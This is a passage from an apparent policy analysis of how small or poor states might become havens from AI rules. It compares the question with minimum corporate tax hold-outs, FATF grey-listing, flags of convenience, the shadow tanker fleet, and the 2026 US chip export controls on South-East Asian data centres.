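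Port City's tax concessions seem to have attracted little business. Daily FT's *Govt. to evaluate BOI, SDP and Port City tax incentives* (2026) reports that Port City projects received corporate tax relief worth 143 million rupees, less than half a million dollars, in the 2023/24 tax year and none in the next. Young companies may have had no profits to shelter, so this could still change. Sri Lanka still competes on tax, since relief for companies under its main investment agency rose 54% to 65 billion rupees.

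Sri Lanka had not signed the 2021 statement or adopted its own top-up tax by mid-2026, according to Abeyawickrama (2026) in *Doing Business In... 2026*. The cost of staying out now falls mostly on Sri Lanka. If a large British company makes $10 million there under a tax holiday, Britain can collect up to $1.5 million that Sri Lanka has given up. The Daily FT opinion column *Redesigning Sri Lanka's tax incentives for the Pillar Two era* (2026) warns that the country is giving up revenue to other governments and still not attracting the investors it wants.

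### Rents or better terms?

Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, three of the four countries that refused to sign in 2021, held out for better terms because they wanted to tax multinationals more heavily than the deal allowed. Two of them later adopted the minimum rate on their own. Only Sri Lanka was protecting an economic rent. All four remained members of the forum and kept negotiating. Refusing to sign was a poor indicator that a country was a haven, since most of the famous havens signed.

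Holding out worked for richer countries. Ireland had the words "at least" removed from "at least 15%", and Ireland, Hungary and Estonia all signed in the last 24 hours after winning concessions (Baker McKenzie's *Emerging Consensus*). The United States gained far more. President Trump disowned the deal in January 2025, and Congress drafted a tax to punish investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In June the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to an exemption, and Congress dropped the proposed tax. The wider membership accepted the exemption in January 2026.

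Other countries can no longer top up the tax on profits that an American group books in a haven, though each country may still charge 15% on what American companies book on its own territory. American companies account for about 32% of all shifted profits. A rule that depends on home countries is weak if the most powerful ones won't apply it to their own firms. Most leading AI developers are also American, so this is a more worrying precedent for AI than anything Sri Lanka did.

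Pillar One has never taken effect, so the countries that refused it have missed no benefit from it. Those that signed had promised not to introduce new digital taxes while they waited for it. Nigeria and other African states took the argument to the United Nations, where developing countries have a majority. In November 2023 a committee of the General Assembly voted 125 to 48 to begin work on a UN tax convention, with most rich countries opposed. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. Negotiators are due to produce a final text in 2027, with separate protocols on taxing cross-border services and on settling disputes, the subjects on which Kenya and Nigeria had found the OECD deal unacceptable. There is no convention yet to sign or break, but the countries that held out are working on a rival set of rules rather than trying to do without rules.

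### Blacklists that work through banks

Governments have put more direct pressure on countries that are lax about dirty money. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, publishes forty recommendations against money laundering and, since 2001, terrorist financing. Officials from other countries visit a state and judge both its laws and how well it applies them. A state that does badly usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, the task force puts it under "increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list, with a plan of reforms to complete. The task force also keeps a separate blacklist of the countries it considers most dangerous, which are North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

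The task force can't fine anyone, but regulators expect foreign banks to look harder at customers in listed countries, and some banks decide that those customers aren't worth the trouble. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 to estimate that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joined the grey list. In an economy of $3 billion, that would be about $230 million, slightly more than the hosting fee in the earlier example of a forbidden AI project.

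The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the grey list. Much of the lost capital is loans that the country would have had to repay, so the loss of income is smaller. Countries also tend to be listed when they are already in trouble, as Pakistan was in 2018, and no statistical method can fully separate the effect of listing from the effect of that trouble. A study of payment records by Matthew Collin and two co-authors found a smaller effect, with listed countries receiving up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sending as many as before.

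All four of the minimum-tax hold-outs have spent time on the grey list since 2017, for reasons unrelated to the tax deal. Pakistan went well beyond passing laws. It completed 34 required actions in four years and imprisoned Hafiz Saeed, the founder of a militant group that India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. But a poor government can fail such a review because it lacks trained investigators. In 2024 the task force changed its criteria so that it would rarely list the least developed countries unless their financial sectors were large.

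### Compliance on paper

Governments threatened with listing often do little more than it takes to stay off the list. In the early 2000s the OECD threatened to name uncooperative tax havens, and 33 jurisdictions promised to share information with foreign tax authorities. By 2004 only five jurisdictions were still refusing. Dharmapala and Hines noted in the 2006 version of their paper that many of the promises depended on OECD members doing the same, and that countries still fell far short of what they had promised.

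In 2009 the G20, the group of the largest economies, tried again. Each haven had to sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging tax information to get off its list, and by the end of the year havens had signed more than 300, some of them with each other. Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman later traced bank deposits and found that when a haven signed a treaty with a country, that country's residents held about 11% less in the haven's banks. But they mostly moved the money to havens that had no such treaty, so the total held offshore hardly changed.

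The Task Force has found a similar gap between rules and practice. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules on its forty recommendations, up from 36% ten years earlier. Yet nearly all of the 120 countries it had assessed scored low or moderate on how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. Governments could evade an AI treaty in the same way, since they can copy a template law on AI testing much faster than they can train people to do the tests.

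International rules require firms that set up companies for clients to check who the customer is. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms do this by posing as consultants and sending more than 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. In almost half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none. Firms in tax havens and in developing countries both followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Inspectors could test AI rules in the same way, by posing as developers and asking data centres around the world for computing power with no questions about its use.

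## Flags of convenience in shipping

A ship on the open ocean is outside every country's territory, so international law puts it under the authority of the country whose flag it flies. That country registers the ship and must check that it meets international safety and labour rules. Other countries' navies normally have no right to board it. The flag also lets the ship into foreign ports, as Bloomberg's *Dark Fleet Seeking Russian Protection as US Seizes Oil Tankers* (2026) explains.

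Many countries register only ships that belong to their own citizens or companies. An open registry accepts foreign ships for a fee, and trade unions call the flags it sells flags of convenience. The world's three largest registries are all open. At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million tons, those in Panama 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport*, a set of statistics from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together the three registries had about 45% of the world's capacity, although Greek, Chinese and Japanese companies own the most shipping.

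Most profit shifted to tax havens goes to rich countries, but poor and small states do well in ship registration. Examples include Liberia, one of the poorest countries in the world, and the Marshall Islands, which have about 40,000 people. Panama is another, though it has since grown rich enough for the World Bank to class it as high-income.

Shipowners used flags of convenience to avoid rules early on. Before the United States entered the Second World War, American-owned ships supplied Europe under Panama's flag because US law barred US-flagged ships from the war zone (RUSI, *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*). After the war, Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted owners with lower taxes and lighter regulation.

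Governments tried to limit flags of convenience by requiring in the law of the sea a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but they never defined the link. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) describes how the rule lost its force. Guinea argued before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that it need not recognise the registration of the ship *Saiga* under the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. In 1999 the judges ruled that a missing link gives other states no ground to challenge a registration, so selling flags to foreigners remained legal.

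### What the fees bring in, and who collects them

The *Appropriations (Financial Year 2026) Act 2025* (2025), passed by the Marshall Islands parliament, the Nitijela, includes $15 million in revenue from the country's ship and company registries. That is 12% of the government's general fund and about $375 per inhabitant. Fishing brings in more, and American grants bring in far more than either. The register held 6,295 ships in April 2026, according to Maritimes.gr's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Achieves 22 Consecutive Years of QUALSHIP 21* (2026), so the government receives at most about $2,400 a year per ship.

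An owner who dislikes the price can move to another flag, which helps keep it low. The Marshall Islands government also has to share the income with International Registries, an American company that runs the registry from Virginia. The company began in 1948 as the operator of Liberia's registry and moved its business to the Marshall Islands after Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, demanded too much money, according to the Marshall Islands Guide's *RMI Ship Registry*. Another American company, LISCR, now has sole management of Liberia's registry (Chambers' *Shipping 2026*, 2026).

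Dharmapala and Hines found that badly governed countries rarely become tax havens because companies don't trust them. Liberia's shipping registry avoids this problem because shipowners deal mainly with an office in the United States, and their ships may never go near Liberia. A private firm could set up an AI haven in the same way, by paying a small state for the use of its laws and running the paperwork from a rich country. That would work for company registrations and permits but not for a data centre, which the host government could seize.

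### How harbour inspections work

Once a foreign ship enters a port, it is in the port country's territory, and officials there can inspect it. This is port state control. Countries coordinate it through regional agreements, of which the best known is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU, with 28 members in Europe and Canada. (Russia has been under suspension since 2022.)

Officers choose which ships to inspect partly by risk, including their flag's record. They check things like fire doors, lifeboats and the crew's contracts. They can order repairs, detain a ship until its owner makes them, and ban it from the region's ports if it keeps failing. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections and found faults in 60% of them, but only 688 led to a detention, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They issued 19 bans.

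The Paris MoU also ranks flags by their detentions over the previous three years. It treats a 7% detention rate as the dividing line and adds a margin for luck. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are:

> 0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07N × 0.93))

Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections. Seven percent of that is 401, and a margin of 32 on either side gives limits of 369 and 433 detentions. A flag with fewer detentions than its lower limit goes on the white list, one with more than its upper limit goes on the black list, and those in between are grey. Panama had 338 detentions, so it is white. India had only one, but it was grey because its lower limit, based on 45 inspections, was zero.

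| Flag | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The average for all flags was about 4%, so the 7% line is generous. A flag can be somewhat worse than average and still be on the white list, as Liberia and Panama are.

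### Safety and labour under the big open flags

By these figures, the large open registries are respectable but not outstanding. In a table published in January 2026 by the ICS, the shipowners' trade body, and reported by MarineLink, the five largest open registries each have at most one bad mark out of 19. This is the industry's assessment of itself, but inspectors elsewhere partly agree. The Marshall Islands has been on the US Coast Guard's list of high-quality flags for 22 years in a row, and in 2026 it was the only one of the three largest registries to qualify (Maritime Professional's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Recognized for 22 Consecutive Years* (2026)).

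Detention rates can't show how much of this is due to the flag. Careful owners may choose flags with good records, and a rusty ship would fail under any flag. It's also unclear how much the inspections have improved safety. The Asia-Pacific agreement, the Tokyo MoU, credits its inspections with a fall in accidents because accident and detention rates have moved closely together (World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*), but newer ships could have lowered both.

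The evidence on labour is thinner. In autumn 2024, Paris MoU inspectors checked wages and employment contracts on 3,863 ships and detained only 30 over what they found. But inspectors check whether crews have contracts and receive the promised pay, not whether the pay is good. Unions mainly complain that open registries let owners hire crews wherever wages are lowest, which is legal. The International Chamber of Shipping (2025), the same trade body, told an American inquiry that global conventions on safety and working conditions govern shipping everywhere. Both claims can be true, since an owner can save a lot of money while meeting an international minimum.

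### Why the largest open registries cleaned up

In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre explains why competition for ships had not pushed standards ever lower. Cheap, lax registration loses its advantage if ports, unions and importing countries act together to exclude badly run ships. Open registries came under pressure to raise their standards, while traditional shipping countries set up second registries with looser rules to win back business. The two groups' standards therefore converged, in what DeSombre calls a race to the middle.

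Rough arithmetic shows why an owner would care about a flag's safety record. Paris MoU ports inspect high-risk ships about every six months, and low-risk ships, which must have a white-listed flag, every two or three years. If a detention costs $200,000 in lost earnings and repairs, a high-risk ship with Cameroon's average detention rate would lose about $128,000 a year, and a low-risk ship with the Marshall Islands' rate would lose about $2,600. Most of that gap comes from the condition of the ships, but a sound ship under a bad flag would still lose time to extra inspections. The $2,400 that the Marshall Islands government earns from each ship is trivial compared with sums like these.

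Publicity also helped. The U.S. Coast Guard (1995) reported that naming the countries and companies behind substandard ships, together with the threat of delays, had led some of them to change their practices. Companies that hire ships also began paying more attention to safety records.

A registry doesn't need a large state behind it to control its ships. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that a few offices in major ports, reputable private inspection companies and a willingness to strike bad ships off the register are enough. Panama recently did some of this after slipping to the Paris grey list. It tightened its screening of new ships, inspected high-risk ships before they reached European ports and returned to the white list. It lost about 5% of its tonnage over the period, according to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three*.

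### Where the worst ships went

Ships that good registries turn away can register under other flags. The ten flags on the current Paris black list are Saint Kitts and Nevis, Palau, Togo, Guinea-Bissau, Belize, Vanuatu, Vietnam, Comoros, Tanzania and Cameroon. Eight of them are developing countries. They accounted for about 5% of inspections from 2023 to 2025 and 20% of detentions.

Guinea-Bissau gave up a $600 million offer to take toxic waste. The waste would have harmed its own people, while a leaky ship under its flag mostly endangers foreign crews and coasts. An AI project that mainly endangered people abroad would be more like the ship.

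The pressure that reformed the big registries has had much less effect on the small ones. From 2016 to 2018 the flags with the most ships banned from Paris MoU ports were Comoros, Tanzania and Togo (Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*), and all three are still on the black list. Liberia has thousands of well-run ships whose owners would leave if its reputation fell. A registry with only badly run ships has no such customers to lose, so the blacklist does it little harm. Port inspections have mostly confined the worst ships to a few flags. That is good enough for fire safety, but confining the most dangerous AI projects to a few countries would not be.

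### Tankers carrying sanctioned oil

Since late 2022, when Western governments capped the price of Russian crude, sellers of sanctioned oil have increasingly relied on a shadow fleet of old tankers whose owners are hard to identify. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz of about 600 tankers, or 17% of the world's total. These tankers carry Iranian and Venezuelan oil as well as Russian, and they need to register under a country's flag.

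Several small registries grew quickly from this business. Benin's fleet grew by almost 50,000% and Gambia's by 574%, while Comoros entered the world's top 30 flags, according to data from the maritime company Windward cited in USM's *Over 50% of sanctioned vessels sail under false flags*. Benin's percentage is so high mostly because it started with very few ships. In 2025, more than 300 such tankers moved through the registries of Gabon, the Cook Islands, Barbados, Comoros and Gambia, often changing flags repeatedly (gCaptain).

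Western governments then pressured the registries. The EU and Britain imposed sanctions on Intershipping Services, a company in the United Arab Emirates that ran Gabon's registry. In May 2025 the US Federal Maritime Commission opened an inquiry into foreign registries, under a law that lets it charge ships up to $1 million a voyage, according to Global Financial Integrity, an American research group. The five small registries began removing sanctioned tankers. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* reports that Panama removed hundreds of sanctioned ships from its registry under diplomatic pressure. Panama's fleet shrank by only 1.9% during the removals, according to the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List.

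The removals suggest that pressure works on small states, even ones that have just found a profitable new business. But governments took a few years to apply that pressure, and the tankers delivered oil throughout.

### Flags that no country granted

Many of the tankers that lost their flags adopted false ones. A ship broadcasts its flag by radio, and its crew can broadcast a false one. At the end of 2025 Windward counted about 285 tankers using fraudulent or unknown registries, almost 45% more than a year earlier (Naftemporiki's *False flags and fraudulent registries on the rise*). The most common were Guinea, with 51 ships; the Netherlands Antilles, which ceased to exist as a country in 2010, with 45; and Guyana, with 44 (USM's *Analysts*).

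Criminals now build websites that imitate a national shipping authority and use them to issue fake certificates. By late November 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had identified 587 falsely flagged ships of all kinds, up from 529 in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Nearly 40 countries had complained that ships were misusing their flags.

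A ship flying a false flag is stateless, and any country's warships may board a ship they reasonably suspect of being stateless. EU forces boarded the tanker *Midag* in the Mediterranean on 13 November, confirmed that its flag was false and let it sail on (The Insider, *EU forces board Russian "shadow fleet" tanker*, 2026). On 1 December they boarded another tanker, the *Soufia 1*, in the Arabian Sea and found that it was also stateless.

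The risk of being boarded has made a real flag attractive again, if a strong country backs it. The Insider's *More than 100 "shadow fleet" oil tankers have switched* (2026) reports research showing that 107 tankers joined Russia's registry between January 2025 and June 2026, enlarging it by 36%. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) shows that shadow tankers under false flags fell from 120 to 48 in the year to September 2026, while Russian-flagged ones carried 36% of the oil the fleet delivered. Russian warships have begun escorting tankers. The IMO's total could still rise because false flags remain common elsewhere, including on 62% of the roughly 430 tankers in the Iranian trade (The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*).

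### What a haven is worth when customers can drop it or forge it

A flag is valuable because other countries respect it, and they can stop respecting it. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that they should be free not to recognize "flags of deceit", meaning states that knowingly shelter the shadow fleet. A ship in that fleet would keep its registration, but its flag state could no longer tell other countries to leave it alone. Proving that a state knowingly shelters these ships would be hard because, as with AI audits, a registry too poor to check its ships can look much like one that is paid not to.

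Selling ship registrations is a precarious business for a small state. Owners leave when the price rises, and the state may have to expel them when a large trading partner complains. If it refuses, its flag may no longer protect the ships that fly it. The state also earns nothing from ships that falsely claim its flag. Guyana, for example, has to explain to other governments that 44 tankers claiming its flag aren't registered there.

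An AI haven would have the same trouble keeping its customers, at least if it sold only registrations. A data centre would find it harder to fake the haven's protection, because police in the country where the building stands can enter it. But a developer could use shell companies and rented servers to lie about where an online service runs, and a country that had never agreed to host it might get the blame.

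A shadow tanker is safer under the flag of Russia, a nuclear power, than under that of Comoros. A developer facing a strict AI treaty might likewise prefer a powerful country that had stayed outside it.

### Ports and networks

Port state control is a market-access condition, meaning that foreigners may do business only if they meet the host's standards. It works because a ship has to enter a port to deliver its cargo, and most owners want to use ports in rich countries. The EU AI Act puts similar pressure on developers, because a hospital or bank in Germany is unlikely to buy software that regulators have ordered off the market.

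The parallel with shipping weakens when customers are willing to break the rules. A tanker has to pass harbour officials to reach a refinery, but a person can reach an AI service in a haven over the internet. Regulators can block the service's address, remove its app and tell banks to refuse its payments. The haven would lose much of its business, but some customers would still reach it, since users can easily disguise their location. These measures can't do much about published model weights.

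AI systems are also harder to inspect than ships. A port officer can close a fire door to see whether it works. A regulator testing an AI service from abroad can see its answers, but can't see whether the developer has secured the model against theft or what it is training next. Ports also get many chances to catch the same ship, while a dangerous AI system might do its damage before regulators get a second chance to catch it.

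Even for ships, the system fails when enough large markets stay out of it. The Paris MoU acknowledges that its inspections don't cover ships that pass its members' coasts without calling at their ports. Sanctioned shadow tankers carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude in September 2026, by FleetLeaks' count, mainly because refineries in countries such as India and China were willing to buy it. An AI haven could likewise survive if a few big countries let its services in. A developer that trains a model for its own use doesn't need foreign customers, although its chips still have to arrive by ship or plane.

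## Computing centres and AI chips

Hosting the training of a frontier model takes far more than selling ship registrations, which a state can do through an office in Virginia. The state needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, as much electricity as a city uses, and someone willing to invest billions of dollars. In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) found that several developing countries could produce computing power cheaply, but few could find buyers abroad.

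Computing centres in South-East Asia found buyers, many of them Chinese companies that American law bars from importing the same chips. In November 2026 the United States moved to stop this business. The host governments' reactions are the best evidence so far of how poorer countries behave when a foreign power enforces a rule on AI.

### Why the cheapest producer attracts almost no investment

Lokshin's model covers 85 countries and treats computing as an export like any other. Each country's production cost depends on its electricity, buildings and hardware, and its capacity limits how much it can produce. Buyers choose the lowest delivered price, which rises with distance, because data takes time to travel, and with distrust. For example, a bank that fears a foreign government will read its data or cut off the service in a dispute will buy computing from that country only at a discount.

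Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of providing computing power, and chips cost roughly the same everywhere. Power and buildings account for most of the rest, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. As an invented example, suppose an hour on one chip costs $2.00 to provide in the United States and $1.70 in Kyrgyzstan. A buyer who adds 20% to the Kyrgyz price for risk will treat it as $2.04 and stay with the American supplier. In the model, distrust among buyers in rich countries eliminates nearly all the exports that low-cost developing countries could otherwise sell them.

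Higher borrowing costs put poor countries at a further disadvantage, because large American cloud companies can borrow much more cheaply than local firms there. Lokshin calculates that a gap of 10 percentage points adds about $0.29 to the cost of a GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one AI chip. A rough check gives the same figure, since an extra 10% a year on a $25,000 chip is $2,500, or about $0.29 for each of the year's 8,760 hours. This is about four times the full range of electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. For a centre with 10,000 chips running all year, the higher borrowing costs would add about $25 million, while the cheapest power in that group would save at most about $6 million.

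Kyrgyzstan ranks as the cheapest potential producer, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centres, enough for roughly 3,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and almost no foreign investment in them. Its real costs may be higher than they appear, because its hydroelectric dams run low in winter and it has to import electricity. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Central Asia's strained power grids and limited network connections, and counts just over 4,700 server racks in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan combined.

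Malaysia, India and Brazil draw the most data-centre investment in the developing world, although they rank only in the middle on cost. Lokshin attributes this to credibility, since buyers want data laws that courts enforce, stable regulation, reliable power contracts and a host government on good terms with their own. Similarly, Dharmapala and Hines found in their study of tax havens that low tax rates did little to attract investment to badly governed countries.

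India and Brazil also benefit from large home markets, and Abungu and colleagues suggest that data-protection laws may force AI companies to do some training in countries such as India. Malaysia's state of Johor gained when neighbouring Singapore stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019.

The model describes customers who can choose among many countries. A developer whose project is illegal everywhere else would have no American price to compare with the haven's, and might pay double. But the developer would still need lenders willing to trust the haven's government with the chips.

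A small country can host a large centre if a foreign company brings the money, chips and customers. Armenia, which has about three million people, is getting 50,000 chips through a $4 billion project by the company Firebird. The United States allows exports of advanced chips to Armenia only under licence, so the project depends on American consent.

### Speed, and the search for sites outside the United States

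Data centres also go where companies can build them quickly. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and estimated that, over the centre's life, a year's delay would cost more than 5% of its total value.

| Setback | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One year's delay | More than $500 million |
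| Doubling of electricity prices | Less than a year's delay |
| Loss of typical state tax breaks | $300 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $170 million |

A centre of that size running at full power uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. Electricity $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour would save it $17.5 million a year, so it would take more than 28 years to make up for one year's delay.

The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest in the model because large projects move fastest there. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, the only developing country of the four.

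A government that can skip public hearings and move a project to the front of the queue for a grid connection has something valuable to offer developers. An AI safety treaty would have no reason to forbid such an offer, since the developer would be avoiding planning law, not AI rules.

American opposition to data centres is making such offers more attractive. In Utah, people protested at the state capitol against a proposed 40,000-acre centre that might use about nine gigawatts. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, expects that hostility from voters in both parties may lead the big technology companies to look for more compliant governments in Latin America. OpenAI has proposed a $25 billion complex in Argentina, whose government is offering large incentives. That project is an expansion, though, and it isn't clear that any company has yet moved a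 major project to Latin America because of protests in the United States.

For now, AI computing capacity is very concentrated. Nearly three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to a count cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found public cloud centres in 39 countries, only 30 of which had AI chips in those centres. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. The three researchers also distinguished countries with chips suited to training models from those with chips suited only to running them.

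### Jobs, tax and electricity

Data centres wouldn't replace lost factory jobs. Lokshin notes that exporting computing power needs capital and energy, whereas outsourced office work needs workers, so it suits countries with spare electricity more than countries with many job-seekers. A 2017 study for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, estimated that a typical large American data centre employed about 1,700 local workers during construction and supported 157 local jobs once it was running. An ordinary Asian shoe factory employs more than 1,000 people.

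The same study estimated that each centre brings state and local governments $1.1 million in revenue a year. AI data centres are now much larger and more expensive, so they could bring in more tax, but governments often forgo it to attract them. The American tax breaks in the Carnegie model are worth about $300 million per centre.

Governments' announced investment totals also exaggerate the benefit, because much of the money goes to foreign chip and server makers. According to Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, which was 35% of all the investment it approved. If the total includes the servers, only a small part of it will reach Malaysian builders and suppliers.

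The host country supplies the electricity. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, more than all of Peninsular Malaysia used at its peak in 2024. Most of this is future demand, since operators book far more power than they use. One former project manager told Mustaffa that operators did so to lock in the price, and that the profit could outweigh the penalty for never using the power.

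Kazakhstan plans to burn coal at Ekibastuz to run data centres for foreign customers, although The Times of Central Asia reports that it has not announced a contract with a major named customer. The country is already short of electricity. Orda's *Kazakhstan's Power Deficit Complicates Its AI Ambitions* describes a proposal to let investors in power plants direct up to 70% of the new capacity to large consumers such as data centres if the other 30% goes to the national grid. For a poor country with frequent blackouts, the extra grid power might be worth more than the jobs at the data centres.

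Water use and carbon emissions can be problems too. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 1,024 chips in the United Arab Emirates, one of the driest countries in the world, uses 34.3 million litres of water a year. At that rate, a centre with 100,000 chips would need more than three billion litres a year. The grid in Bangladesh, which hopes to build its own AI centres, emits about 0.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

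### American chip controls

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued for governing AI through its hardware. Frontier developers need very large numbers of chips, which officials can count and only a few companies can make. The paper also called for trials of any such system, and compared them to the experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested whether seismographs could measure each other's nuclear explosions. American export controls have since become an unplanned trial.

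The United States has barred sales of its most advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips abroad. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes how South-East Asian governments presented themselves as neutral and did business with both powers.

In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) cites an estimate that China rents 23% of its computing power abroad in 2026. About two-thirds of that comes from South-East Asia, which would be roughly 15% of China's total. Garcia Herrero links at least 32% of data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China. The share could be as high as 63%, because the tenants of many centres are unknown.

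In November a scandal broke over ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. American officials already suspected that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Within days the US Commerce Department issued the rule that closed the rental gap.

The rule took effect on 19 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

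They also need a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, so almost every AI data centre exceeds it. Centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips.

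These controls do not concern AI safety. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), gives national security as the reason for them and does not mention dangerous models. An American company could send 100,000 chips to Johor for a reckless training run without the new licence, but if a Chinese company trained a harmless translation model there on 1,000 chips, the data centre's owner would need one.

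However, the rule threatens host states as well as the companies. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the United States will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict their trade more broadly. Members of a strict treaty could make the same threat against AI havens.

### How the host countries reacted

Malaysia earned the most from the gap and had the fewest controls. Data-centre investment rose from 1.25 billion ringgit in 2021 to 95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and doesn't make data centres disclose their customers. After allegations of smuggling, it began requiring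 permits in July 2025 for American AI chips leaving the country.

Serving Chinese customers was widely regarded as legal until the new rule. According to the rule's text, some earlier deals were already illegal, but the law firm Morrison Foerster considers that position contestable. Malaysia was therefore earning money from a gap in another country's law, much as Mexico's battery recyclers did.

The government's tone changed quickly in November. On the 10th the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation. Three days later his ministry denied that it had cleared the company and said it was checking whether chips had left the country. On the 18th, two days after Washington announced the rule, Johari told operators to comply with it (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). When the United States blacklisted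 Megaspeed and six related firms, Malaysia told data centres not to rent space to these firms or serve them.

Malaysia may not be able to do much more. On 1 December Johari asked the US for the names of the companies importing Nvidia chips, because Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the rules itself (CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026)). A country that doesn't require import licences or disclosure of customers will have few such records.

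Singapore, though a high-income state, had a similar problem with companies using it as a legal address. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billings in the quarter that ended in October 2024, but a minister told parliament the following February that products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Much of the trade passed through Singapore only on paper, like the profits that companies book in tax havens.

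Singapore's prosecutors have since charged five people with offences such as fraud and money laundering, and four firms with false representation (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). These are offences under Singapore's own law, so the government can punish people for lying about where chips are going without enforcing American policy. Singapore has also complained that American investigators gave it little help, and it is now asking Washington to give its companies "trusted access".

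Indonesia had less to lose and responded mainly with diplomacy. Its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, announced a common position across ministries, continued enforcement against misuse of data centres, and talks with Washington about licences (Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026)). She urged data centres to find out who their customers are and what those customers use the computers for. Inspectors under a safety treaty would need similar information about use, but Indonesia has so far only urged companies to collect it.

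The Gulf states had already sided with the United States. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the United States authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips. These monarchies have the money and energy that poor countries lack, but they too had to satisfy the US government before they could build their computing centres.

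### What compliance cost, and why it may not last

The controls started to hurt the data-centre industry before the rule was published. Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. YTL Power, a Malaysian company whose data-centre business works with Nvidia, lost an eighth of its market value in a week. One insider in Shanghai, interviewed by Mustaffa, guessed that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia might never be built.

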